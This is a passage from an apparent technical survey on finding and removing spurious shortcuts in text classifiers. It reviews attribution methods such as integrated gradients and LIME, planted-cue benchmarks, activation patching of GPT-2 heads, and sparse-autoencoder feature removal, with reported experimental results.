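Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from axioms, such as the rule that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the claims that only this method meets the axioms, and prove its uniqueness from four different sets of axioms. Axioms don't settle every dispute between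 methods. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while a rival method from economics attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective.

The method found a suspected shortcut in a network that predicts the type of answer a question needs. The name "charles" pushed the network towards predicting a yes/no answer, as in a question about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish. Replacing the name in such questions would test whether the network relies on it.

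### LIME and the newsgroup headers

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy z and record its output f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text x. Copies that keep more of the words count for more.
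4. Choose at most K words and fit a linear model g by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

The weights of g are the attributions. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas integrated gradients needs access to the network itself.

The width σ can change LIME's scores. When all four combinations of the two toy words have equal weight, LIME gives "Spielberg" −0.1 and "no" −1.4. When σ is so small that the copy lacking both words has almost no weight, the scores approach the leave-one-out values of −1.5 and −2.8. LIME also samples the copies at random, so two runs can give different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in LIME's results.

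LIME's best-known success with text came from the discussion-group messages on which a linear classifier had learned to rely on "keith" and "caltech". Ribeiro and colleagues trained a non-linear support vector machine on word counts to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94.0% of held-out messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

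The researchers tested the classifier on 819 web pages about each subject, and it got 57.3% right. A second version, trained after they had removed many such words by hand, scored lower on the original test messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers with no training in machine learning also made the classifier much better on the web pages by marking unsuitable words in ten explanations in each of three rounds. Each sequence of workers took about 11 minutes in total.

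Counting how often each word appears under each label would also have exposed "Posting", because it is so strongly associated with atheism. LIME added evidence that this classifier used the word. The example also predates transformers, and a classifier that uses only word counts is easier to explain.

### A linear model that imitates the network

LIME fits a new linear model for each text. An analyst can instead fit one bag-of-words model, which sees only word counts, to a network's outputs over a whole dataset:

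1. Run the network on a large set of texts and record its scores. The texts don't need labels.
2. Fit a regularised linear model that predicts these scores from word counts.
3. On texts left out of the fitting, measure how closely the imitation reproduces the network's scores.
4. Read the strongest weights, with the same precautions as for any linear classifier.

Fitting the model to the network's outputs rather than the true labels makes a difference. On the Stormfront data, Kennedy and colleagues' linear classifier wrongly flagged far more newspaper articles than BERT did. A model fitted to BERT's outputs would have had to learn BERT's lower scores.

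The imitation can still mislead. Suppose that "Spielberg" and "no" each occur in a tenth of all texts, independently of each other. The best imitation of the toy network then gives "Spielberg" a weight of 1.02 and "no" a weight of −0.28. It scores "no Spielberg" at about 0.8, while the network scores it at −1.5. The imitation is nearly right on most texts, but it is badly wrong on the one in a hundred that contains both words.

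| Method | "Spielberg" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty text | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Imitation over the dataset | 1.02 | −0.28 |

All of these numbers are correct, but the first three describe one sentence, while the last describes the name's average effect across the dataset. An analyst searching for shortcuts usually wants the average, but an imitation fitted to unaltered texts gives only correlational evidence about the network. If "Steven" always appears with "Spielberg", the imitation will probably divide the weight between them even if the network's predictions don't depend on "Steven".

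Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words per text, so they knew which words an explanation should identify. LIME, which approximates a classifier near a single text, recovered more than 90% of those words. A method that approximated the whole classifier at once, though not with word weights, recovered far fewer. A procedure that removed words one after another also recovered far fewer, especially on decision trees, where removing a single word often changed nothing.

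### From single texts to a list of suspects

To audit a classifier with attributions, the analyst has to combine them across texts. Ribeiro and colleagues rank each word by the square root of its summed absolute weights over many texts, then choose a few texts that together cover the high-ranking words. The ranking mixes genuine and spurious words because a good classifier depends on both.

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, automated much of the sorting. Wang and Culotta had needed people to label example words for this. The newer procedure has three steps:

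1. Score every token in every text and average the scores by word. The researchers used BERT's attention, meaning how much the last layer draws on each token when it computes the list for the whole text, and multiplied it by the probability of the predicted label. They lowered the scores of rare words.
2. Run the same classifier on a dataset from another domain, put both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract. A word that matters for film reviews but not for restaurant reviews moves up the list. "Good" matters for both and moves down.
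3. Replace each remaining suspect with words of similar meaning and measure accuracy again. Drop the suspect if accuracy hardly changes.

The third step is for words like "delicious", which are genuine but matter only for restaurants. The classifier should handle a synonym of "delicious" equally well.

Three crowd workers judged each word on the resulting lists. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they considered spurious.

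| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products on Amazon | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Using integrated gradients instead of attention gave similar results, with 34% for films and 60% for Yelp. The list for kitchen products included the brand names "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". The film list included "recycled", which is a doubtful case because a critic who calls a plot recycled is complaining about it.

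These percentages measure whether people think a word is irrelevant to sentiment. The evidence that the classifier relies on the word comes from the replacements, which are rough. In one complaint about bread going stale, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched the label from negative to positive, but the edited text asks for something to "keep loaf I made fresh", and that odd English could also have caused the switch. Step 2 also misses shortcuts common to both datasets, because they will look genuine. Kitchen and electronics reviews, for instance, both come from Amazon and could share such shortcuts.

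A case with a known answer is more informative. The classifier's task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which female surgeons and male non-surgeons had been made ten times rarer. The procedure ranked six of 12 gendered words, such as "she" and "mr", in its top ten and nine in its top 50, without being given the list of words.

Masking the detected shortcut words during training had mixed effects. It raised a kitchen-review classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 71.5% to 72.8%. For the biographies, it shrank the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, but mainly because accuracy on women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%.

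### Reducing a text to the words that fix its label

A list of single words misses shortcuts made of several words. In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) look for what they call inference patterns, small groups of tokens paired with the label they lead to. They rank the tokens of a text using integrated gradients, then mask them one by one, starting with the least important, until the predicted label changes. The tokens still visible just before the change form the pattern. A negative text might be reduced to "don't like".

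They then check each pattern on data from another source and call it a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

- The classifier gives the pattern's label to more than 50% of the texts from the other source that contain its tokens.
- On the original data, the classifier is right in more than 70% of the cases where it gives that label to a text with those tokens.
- On the other source, F1 is more than 5 points lower for texts with those tokens than for all texts.

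They applied this to two RoBERTa models, one trained on MNLI with ANLI as the other source, and one trained on tweet sentiment with Amazon reviews as the other source. The table shows some of the patterns that met all three conditions. For the sentence pairs, the tokens are in the hypothesis.

| Tokens | Label | Given this label, other source | Correct, original data | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
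| never | Contradiction | 80.3% | 99.3% | −9.0 |
| not | Contradiction | 55.0% | 94.5% | −55.6 |
| soon | Neutral | 64.1% | 100.0% | −6.5 |
| is, always | Neutral | 60.8% | 96.6% | −5.2 |
| worst | Negative | 97.5% | 81.7% | −25.4 |
| Excellent | Positive | 96.2% | 100.0% | −7.2 |

Finding the negation words confirms a cue that others had found by counting. "Soon" and "is always", which Haraguchi and colleagues describe as new, were found without anyone having to suggest them first.

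"Worst" and "Excellent" count as shortcuts here because the procedure identifies shortcuts by performance alone, though they are not spurious cues in the way "Spielberg" is. Haraguchi and colleagues explain that Amazon reviews labelled neutral often mix praise with complaints, and that the classifier seems to react to only one of the two.

The figures also don't isolate the effect of individual words. A review that contains "worst" usually contains other complaints, so a 97.5% rate of negative labels would be unsurprising even if the classifier ignored the word. F1 also depends on the mix of labels, which differs between reviews with "worst" and reviews in general.

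The reduction can also mislead, because if the label never changes, the program keeps the last visible token, however little it matters. This must happen often with the label the network gives to a fully masked text. Editing the sentences with "soon" would be a direct check.

### Grading the methods with a planted cue

Nobody knows in advance which words a network trained on ordinary data relies on, so it's hard to tell a wrong attribution from a correct but surprising one. In one film review, for example, "eastwood" ranked first in importance by gradient length, last by another gradient method, and in between by integrated gradients.

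Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got round this by planting shortcuts. They added extra examples to a dataset, making it 20% larger, inserted made-up words into these examples, and let those words determine the label. They planted three kinds of cue:

- **Single token:** one made-up word means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same words determine the label only if a third made-up word is also present.
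- **Ordered pair:** the two words determine the label only when both are present, and their order decides which label. A summary by Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, gives the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets label 0 because "zeroa" comes first.

For the last two kinds, they also put some of the words into ordinary examples without changing the label, so a network could not do well by reacting to one word alone.

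They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word, on short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. On test texts whose labels followed the planted rule, every network trained with the planted examples was right at least 99.7% of the time, while networks trained without them were right 50% of the time. This shows that the first group had learned the rule and that nothing else in those texts predicted the label.

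An attribution method does well if it ranks the planted words first. The table shows the share of planted words among the top-ranked tokens for the short film reviews, counting only the top token when the cue is a single token and the top two for the other cues.

| Network | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Length of the gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% |
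| BERT | Gradient × input | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 71% | 58% | 71% |
| BERT | LIME, unknown-word token | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| BERT | LIME, mask token | 98% | 62% | 78% |
| LSTM | Length of the gradient | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100% | 72% | 83% |
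| LSTM | LIME, unknown-word token | 100% | 84% | 85% |

The simplest method, taking the length (L2 norm) of each token's gradient, worked best for BERT. Averaging the gradient's entries instead lets positive and negative values cancel, and the score for a single token fell from 99% to 41%. The length shows that a word matters but not which label it favours, because it has no sign. The method did almost as well on the longer reviews, with a low of 87%, but on the LSTM it usually found only one of two planted words.

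The all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text did badly on BERT, scoring exactly the same as multiplying the gradient by the input once. This is probably because BERT rescales each token's numbers right after the embedding step. Shrinking them towards zero then changes almost nothing until they are very close to zero, so the points between the input and the baseline add no information. Using the embedding of the mask token as the baseline helped in most cases.

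LIME's score also depended on the token that replaces removed words and on the number of copies. For a token in context, switching from the unknown-word token to the mask token lowered the score from 88% to 62%. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because the mask token appears in BERT's pretraining but not in its training on the task. For ordered pairs in the toxicity data, the score was 75% with 1,000 copies and 51% with 100.

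An attribution method must do well on this test to be trusted, but a good score isn't enough to show that it will find natural shortcuts. The planted words were nonsense, they predicted the label perfectly, and every text used for scoring contained them. An ordinary name that predicts the label nine times in ten may be harder to find than "zeroa", and a cue such as formal style has no particular token to highlight. Each result also comes from a single training run.

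### When the auditor does not know the cue

An auditor who knows the cue can check whether the attributions highlight it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help an auditor who doesn't know the cue. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They note that all their evidence comes from images, and they refer to Bastings and colleagues for text.

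They trained some networks to rely on the cue and others not to, then compared the networks' attribution maps using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. On dog photographs with a tag, integrated gradients maps for the network that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.79 to an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity was 0.77 for the network that ignored the tag, so someone who saw that network's map would wrongly conclude that it used the tag. The blurred background was hard to detect even for an auditor who knew about it.

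The planted-word scores for text don't measure false alarms of this kind, but running the same test on the networks trained without planted examples would. If the length of the gradient also ranks "zeroa" first in a BERT that never learned the rule, its 99% score partly reflects a tendency to highlight strange words.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for the defective classifier was 4 among people who saw only its predictions, and 3 among people who saw an explanation from any of three methods but did not know about the cue. The researchers conclude that none of the methods led uninformed participants to reject the classifier. The explanations made people more doubtful, but one of the three methods also lowered the rating of a sound classifier. Among people told about possible cues,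 the median was as low as 2 only for those who saw a method that tests named concepts.

Ribeiro and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result with a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Twelve of 27 participants mentioned snow as a possible feature before seeing explanations, and 25 did afterwards. But the explanations highlighted the snow directly, in photographs chosen to include it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

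Text may be an easier case, because readers can immediately name a highlighted word, and averaging over thousands of texts can reveal a word that would not look suspicious in any single explanation. The closest test of this used biographies, where the procedure found nine of the 12 gendered words. However, that data had an unusually strong cue, and the test did not require people to recognise the cue themselves.

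These grades do not carry over to today's large language models. The text results come from BERT, RoBERTa and older networks trained on one task. Bastings and colleagues caution that models of a different size or depth may behave differently, and they found that the best method for BERT did poorly on an LSTM. A developer who fine-tunes a large model can plant a cue in its training data and grade the methods on that model before trusting any of them. If the model is available only through a service that returns its answers, gradients are unavailable, leaving only leave-one-out, LIME and imitation.

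## Tracing shortcuts through attention heads and sparse features

Attribution scores show which input words moved a prediction, but not what the network did with them. An analyst who can run the network directly can also change its internal values and see how the prediction changes. Researchers have used this approach to find the parts of a network that use an actor's name to rate a film, and to stop a profession classifier from using gender. They had set up the shortcut themselves in both experiments. In the second, deleting a few kinds of word from the text worked about as well.

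### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one activation, computed on one text, with the corresponding activation from a slightly different text:

1. Run the network on the original text and record its score.
2. Run it on a second text that differs only in the cue, for example in the director's name, and store the activations.
3. Run it on the original text again, but give one component the value stored in step 2. The later layers then compute as usual.

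The component's effect is the score in step 3 minus the score in step 1.

The toy network from earlier gives "The director is no Spielberg" a score of −1.5, with u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" makes both units 0. If the original sentence is run with u₂ set to its value from the "Kevin" version, the score rises to 0, while doing the same with u₁ changes nothing. The name therefore affects this sentence's score only through u₂.

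Patching uses a stored value from an ordinary text, so it avoids placeholders. However, the resulting mixture of old and new activations may never occur in an unaltered run. Path patching, a refinement, also controls which later components receive the new value, so it can separate a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through other components.

### Actor names planted in film reviews

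Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used path patching on a shortcut whose effect they could measure. They cut IMDb film reviews to two sentences each and used an entity recogniser to find actors' names. In a small share of the training reviews, they replaced these names with a "good" actor if the review was favourable and a "bad" actor if it was unfavourable. They chose the actors arbitrarily, with Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler as one pair, and matched the gender of the original name.

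The researchers trained GPT-2 to answer A for a negative review or B for a positive one. Each of the roughly 10,000 test reviews came in three versions, with the original actor's name, the good actor's name or the bad actor's name. The table shows average accuracy over four models, each with its own pair of actors, when the planted names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews.

| Test reviews | Original name | Good actor | Bad actor |
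|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Unfavourable | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. Depending on the actors, accuracy on unfavourable reviews with the good actor ranged from 16% to 56%. When planted names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, none of the four models got more than about 7% of those unfavourable reviews right. In a test with rarer names, a name that appeared with its usual label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by four points.

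### The heads that respond to the name

An attention module consists of several heads, which separately determine how much to take from each token and what to pass on. To find the heads that respond to the planted name, Eshuijs and colleagues patched one model on 200 favourable reviews that named the bad actor. In the second version of each review, a random name of the same gender and the same number of tokens replaced the actor's name. They measured the effect on

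LD = score for A − score for B

Head 2 in layer 11 (counting from zero) had the largest direct effect, followed by two heads in layer 10. Eshuijs and colleagues call these Label Heads. The feed-forward modules had almost no direct effect on the output, but a second round of patching showed that the Label Heads depended on them, especially on the one in the first layer. In the researchers' account, the feed-forward modules add information about the actor to the name's tokens. The Label Heads then carry this information to the last token, where it pushes the answer towards one label.

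To check this account, they patched only this route into reviews with a random name. On favourable reviews, the bad actor's name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the route alone lowered it by 11.0. On unfavourable reviews, the name raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and the route alone raised it by 11.4. The rest of the effect must travel by other routes.

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose a reviewer writes that they were excited to start a Morgan Freeman film, then that they dozed off. What the Label Heads take from "Freeman" is fixed before the model processes the words about dozing off. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model makes an intermediate decision before it has processed the whole review.

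"Decision" may be too strong. The Label Heads affect the output at the last token, which has access to the full review and partly determines how much attention they give the name. The rest of the network also contributes to the final score, and the researchers leave open whether later layers cancel the heads' effect when the context makes the name irrelevant. The argument also depends on the model processing text in one direction, so it doesn't apply to BERT, where each token's activations can reflect the words after it.

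### Head-based Token Attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first keeps the heads whose output at the last token changes LD by more than a chosen threshold. It then scores each input token i:

HTA(i) = Σ A_i × LD(x_i W)

The sum runs over the heads that were kept. A_i is the share of a head's attention from the last token to token i, x_i is token i's activation at the input to the head's layer, and W is the matrix the head applies to what it copies. If a head gives 40% of its attention to "Sandler", and the information copied from that token would favour "negative" by 3 at full attention, the head adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the token's score.

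The researchers tested whether the size of the score could distinguish the bad actor's name from a random name in 1,000 favourable reviews. HTA and LIME both did this better than integrated gradients. Their AUCs were about equal, but HTA separated the scores of the two kinds of name more widely, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. HTA also takes much less computation, because it runs the network once, while LIME runs it at least a thousand times.

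On reviews without planted names, HTA also picked out numerical ratings, a known natural shortcut. In one review that ended with "4/10", HTA scored "10" highest, where the verdict becomes clear, while LIME and integrated gradients gave the rating hardly any importance. HTA's scores can also mislead an analyst. If the network gathers the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, HTA will give the full stop a high score, even though the network isn't relying on punctuation.

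### Switching the heads off

If a few heads carry the shortcut, switching them off should weaken it. The table gives accuracy after Eshuijs and colleagues switched off these heads, with the change in points in brackets. The figures match the model trained with Tom Hanks as the good actor and Nicolas Cage as the bad one, so they describe a single model.

| Test reviews | Original name | Good actor | Bad actor |
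|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 82.2% (−0.3) | 89.4% (−8.3) | 81.4% (+18.5) |
| Unfavourable | 73.1% (+0.6) | 61.8% (+30.2) | 74.8% (−13.9) |

The average accuracy lost to a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original names hardly changed. Accuracy dropped by 8.3 and 13.9 points where the planted name pointed to the right label, but only because the model lost the shortcut's help. Some of the shortcut remained: accuracy on unfavourable reviews that named Hanks was still 11 points lower than on the same reviews with their original names. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for those that are switched off. They don't compare the result with switching off other heads or masking the names.

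The method may also work less well on natural cues. When planted names were rarer in training, the shortcut involved more components. At the lowest frequencies, the most important head no longer responded differently to planted and random names. The heads also differed from model to model, so an analyst has to search for them again after each training run.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single head or unit usually responds to many different things, so a person often can't tell what switching it off removes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to split activations into parts that people can describe. It is a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

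x = b + Σ f_i(x) v_i + ε(x)

The vector v_i is the direction of sparse feature i, f_i(x) ≥ 0 is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. A common way to train an SAE is to minimise the squared length of ε(x) plus a penalty on the sum of the f_i, so that most features are zero on any one text. Training needs a large amount of ordinary text but no labels. To find out what a feature represents, people read the passages where it is most active. Switching the feature off means setting f_i to zero and leaving the rest of the sum unchanged. Because features are directions, the rotation argument against reading individual coordinates does not apply to them. But in the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues trained for a small language model in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), ε(x) still made up 1% to 15% of the variance in x.

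### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used sparse features, in a method they call SHIFT, to remove a shortcut from a classifier without any examples in which the shortcut fails. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

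1. Estimate how much switching off each sparse feature would change the classifier's performance on the training data, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person read the passages where each remaining feature is active and mark those irrelevant to the task.
3. Switch off the marked features.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same data with these features still off.

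Measuring the effects in step 1 directly would take a separate run for each feature, so Marks and colleagues estimated them with integrated gradients. They applied the method to features rather than input words, using ten points between each feature's actual value and zero. This left 67 features, of which they marked 55 as irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.

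In a later version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and marked 43 of 46 features. The table gives the accuracy at predicting profession on the balanced test data and the accuracy for the worst of the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
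| As many random features off | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Individual units off | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Concept similarities | 83.3% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as training on balanced data. The original Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. After SHIFT, they matched it 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a classifier that ignores gender. Retraining helped because profession was the main signal left in the data once the gender features were turned off.

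Removing random features, as a control, had no effect. Switching off individual units worked much worse than removing sparse features, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose the units. The "concept similarities" row is a method without SAEs, in which the classifier's only inputs are how similar the network's activations are to those for a list of concepts. This method beat SHIFT on Gemma before retraining, but not after.

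### How much of the gain comes from single words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, presents evidence that this task is too easy to validate the method. ("Bias in Bios" is the name of the biography dataset.) Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues switched off belong to the embedding layer, where each token still has the same numbers in every text. A feature there can only respond to particular tokens, such as "she". The post compares switching off these ten with switching off the other 45:

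| Features off, without retraining | All | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| 45 later features | 84% | 58.5% |

Removing only the ten embedding features produces about nine tenths of the gain in overall accuracy. Removing only the 45 later features produces more than eight tenths, so the gain can't be divided between the two sets. The same information about gender probably enters at the embedding layer and passes through the later ones. But in the worst group, removing the embedding features works clearly better than removing the later ones.

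The post's simplest alternative, which uses no SAE, is to delete pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, then train a linear classifier on Pythia's layer 1, still using data in which gender and profession coincide. Accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. After the same deletion, a classifier that used only the average of a different model's token embeddings reached 92.7%, so profession in this dataset can largely be predicted from which words occur.

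The match does depend on the layer. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. An analyst who chose the better layer by its score on balanced data would be using information that SHIFT doesn't use. But layer 1 also takes less compute, so an analyst could choose it without that information, which makes this a weak defence of the more complicated method.

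A commenter on the post agrees that deleting words works as well as SHIFT on this task, so SHIFT doesn't beat simpler methods here. The commenter treats whether SHIFT works as intended as a separate question, and argues that it does, because it could have left enough gender information for the retrained classifier to recover but didn't. The commenter also rejects the defence that SHIFT would still work where deleting words fails. If SHIFT succeeded only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, it would fail in the same places.

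This matters most for cues that no word list would catch, such as the formal prose of professional beer critics. According to the reply, the results without embedding features are only very weak evidence that SHIFT would handle such cues. The Gemma experiment used no embedding features and still reached 95.0% accuracy. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy on Pythia from 59% to 90% with one SAE of a newer kind, in layer 4. But a feature in a layer after the embedding can also respond mainly to "she", so these results don't show that SHIFT can remove a cue that isn't tied to particular words.

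According to the reply, SHIFT's one remaining advantage is that it can expose a cue nobody has noticed, whereas someone who deletes words must already know which ones to delete. This is true in principle, but the experiment on biographies doesn't test it, because Marks and colleagues knew what to look for. They built the training data around gender and then sorted the features themselves. A fairer test would have the features sorted by people who don't know about the cue.

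### Benchmarks of cue removal

Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT to compare SAEs with each other. Their measure, later called spurious correlation removal (SCR), is

SCR = (A_off − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

where A is accuracy on balanced data for the classifier with features off, the original biased classifier, and one trained directly on the intended label. SHIFT without retraining would score 0.86 on Pythia by this measure. A language model can replace the person who judges the features, though its ratings agreed only moderately with human labels for gender (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A faster version needs no judge, but selects features with a classifier trained to predict the spurious cue, so it works only for a cue that is already known and labelled.

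Gemma's biased classifiers mostly used profession rather than gender, although both predicted the training labels perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues had to reverse the task to get a measurable improvement, removing profession to better predict gender. They also ran SCR on Amazon reviews in which product category and sentiment coincide. The LessWrong reply suggests these reviews as a better way to compare SHIFT with word deletion, but Karvonen and colleagues compare only SAEs with one another.

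*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes SCR and a related measure, targeted probe perturbation (TPP). TPP switches off the features tied to one class and checks whether the classifier for that class gets worse while the others don't. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) concluded that neither should be used to evaluate SAEs. Chanin ran SCR five times on the same SAE with 500 features off. The average score was only 0.351, and the scores varied so much that two SAEs would have to differ by 0.086 for a single comparison to be reliable. At that setting, SCR scores also fell as SAEs received more training. On artificial data, where the true features are known, SCR scores with many features off tended to be lower for SAEs that had recovered the true features better.

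Switching off sparse features may still remove shortcuts, since SCR does measure an improvement on balanced data. But if poorly trained SAEs can remove a cue as well as good ones, removing it is weak evidence that the features match the concepts people read into them. Ranking SAEs by SCR also requires repeated runs. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, uses higher SCR scores on Pythia as evidence that its features separate concepts better.

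A trained SAE may not be necessary for this kind of removal. On Gemma 3 4B, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests a list of concepts built without training an SAE. Combining enough of the list's units removed a class as cleanly as a trained SAE did, and slightly more cleanly at the largest number of units. But the comparison uses TPP, so Chanin's criticism applies to it too.

The best way to select features for removal can depend on the stereotype. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to reduce stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B without harming its ability to recognise demographic groups. Selecting features by their estimated effect on the output worked better for race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model still recognised names. Selecting them by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education.

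### Sparse features against simpler baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report the broadest negative result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained probes for 113 classification tasks, mostly on Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score, first from five ordinary methods and then with SAE probes added. SAE probes won on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also didn't help on average when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

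The tests under distribution shift are the most directly relevant to shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered texts, such as texts in another language. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations generalised better than a probe on sparse features.

They then tested whether spurious features caused these failures. For three tasks where the SAE probe had done badly, they took its eight strongest features. One language model described the features, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", the top-ranked feature responded to mentions of living rooms, and the lowest to objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the top-ranked feature gave small gains in AUC on the altered texts, 0.024 for this task and 0.052 for a second. For the third task, recognising politicians,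 the paper reports a rise of 0.077 but concludes that all eight features are needed, so the AUC probably fell instead.

Sparse features helped Kantamneni and colleagues notice spurious correlations and poor data, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. An analyst should therefore try word counts, a linear model or masking first, and move to sparse features when those find nothing or when the suspected cue involves more than individual words.

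Sparse features may still be useful for exploring a classifier when nobody has guessed which cues it uses. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that lists the features most closely related to each predicted class and compares the classifier's errors on texts that activate a feature with its errors on the whole dataset. On news articles, it found a feature associated with science and technology stories that the classifier had wrongly labelled as business. Some features tied to world news looked spurious or were hard to interpret. These comparisons show only correlations, so an analyst would still have to switch the feature off or edit the texts to test for a causal effect.

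## Naming a suspected cue and testing it with edited texts

The description of a sparse feature can name a cue. An analyst may also name one, such as "formal tone", after reading a classifier's errors. A name like this is only a guess until someone can say which texts have the cue. If two analysts disagree about whether a review is formal, they can't count how often formality goes with a low rating, or confirm that an edit has removed it.

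A rule such as "The text has no contractions, and its words average more than five letters" settles such disagreements, because it is either true or false of any review and a program can check it across a whole dataset. But this rule is narrower than the idea of formality. A formal letter written in short words doesn't satisfy it, so a classifier whose predictions don't depend on the rule may still rely on formality.

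Ravuru and Srivastava built their procedure, UNMASK, around such rules. A language model writes each suspected cue as a line of Python code that returns true or false. Programs then use that line to count the cue and to check that an edit has removed it.

### From 625 proposals to ten rules

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch, each with a description and a rule.
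2. A program runs each rule on the batch it came from. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the results fit the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty rules.
3. A statistical test keeps the rules that are tied to a label.
4. A screen checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the cue is present but the label is wrong.
5. GPT-4o edits the cue out of some texts, and a program measures how the classifier's output changes.

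On MNLI, step 1 produced 625 proposals, and 172 remained after step 2 and the removal of near-duplicates.

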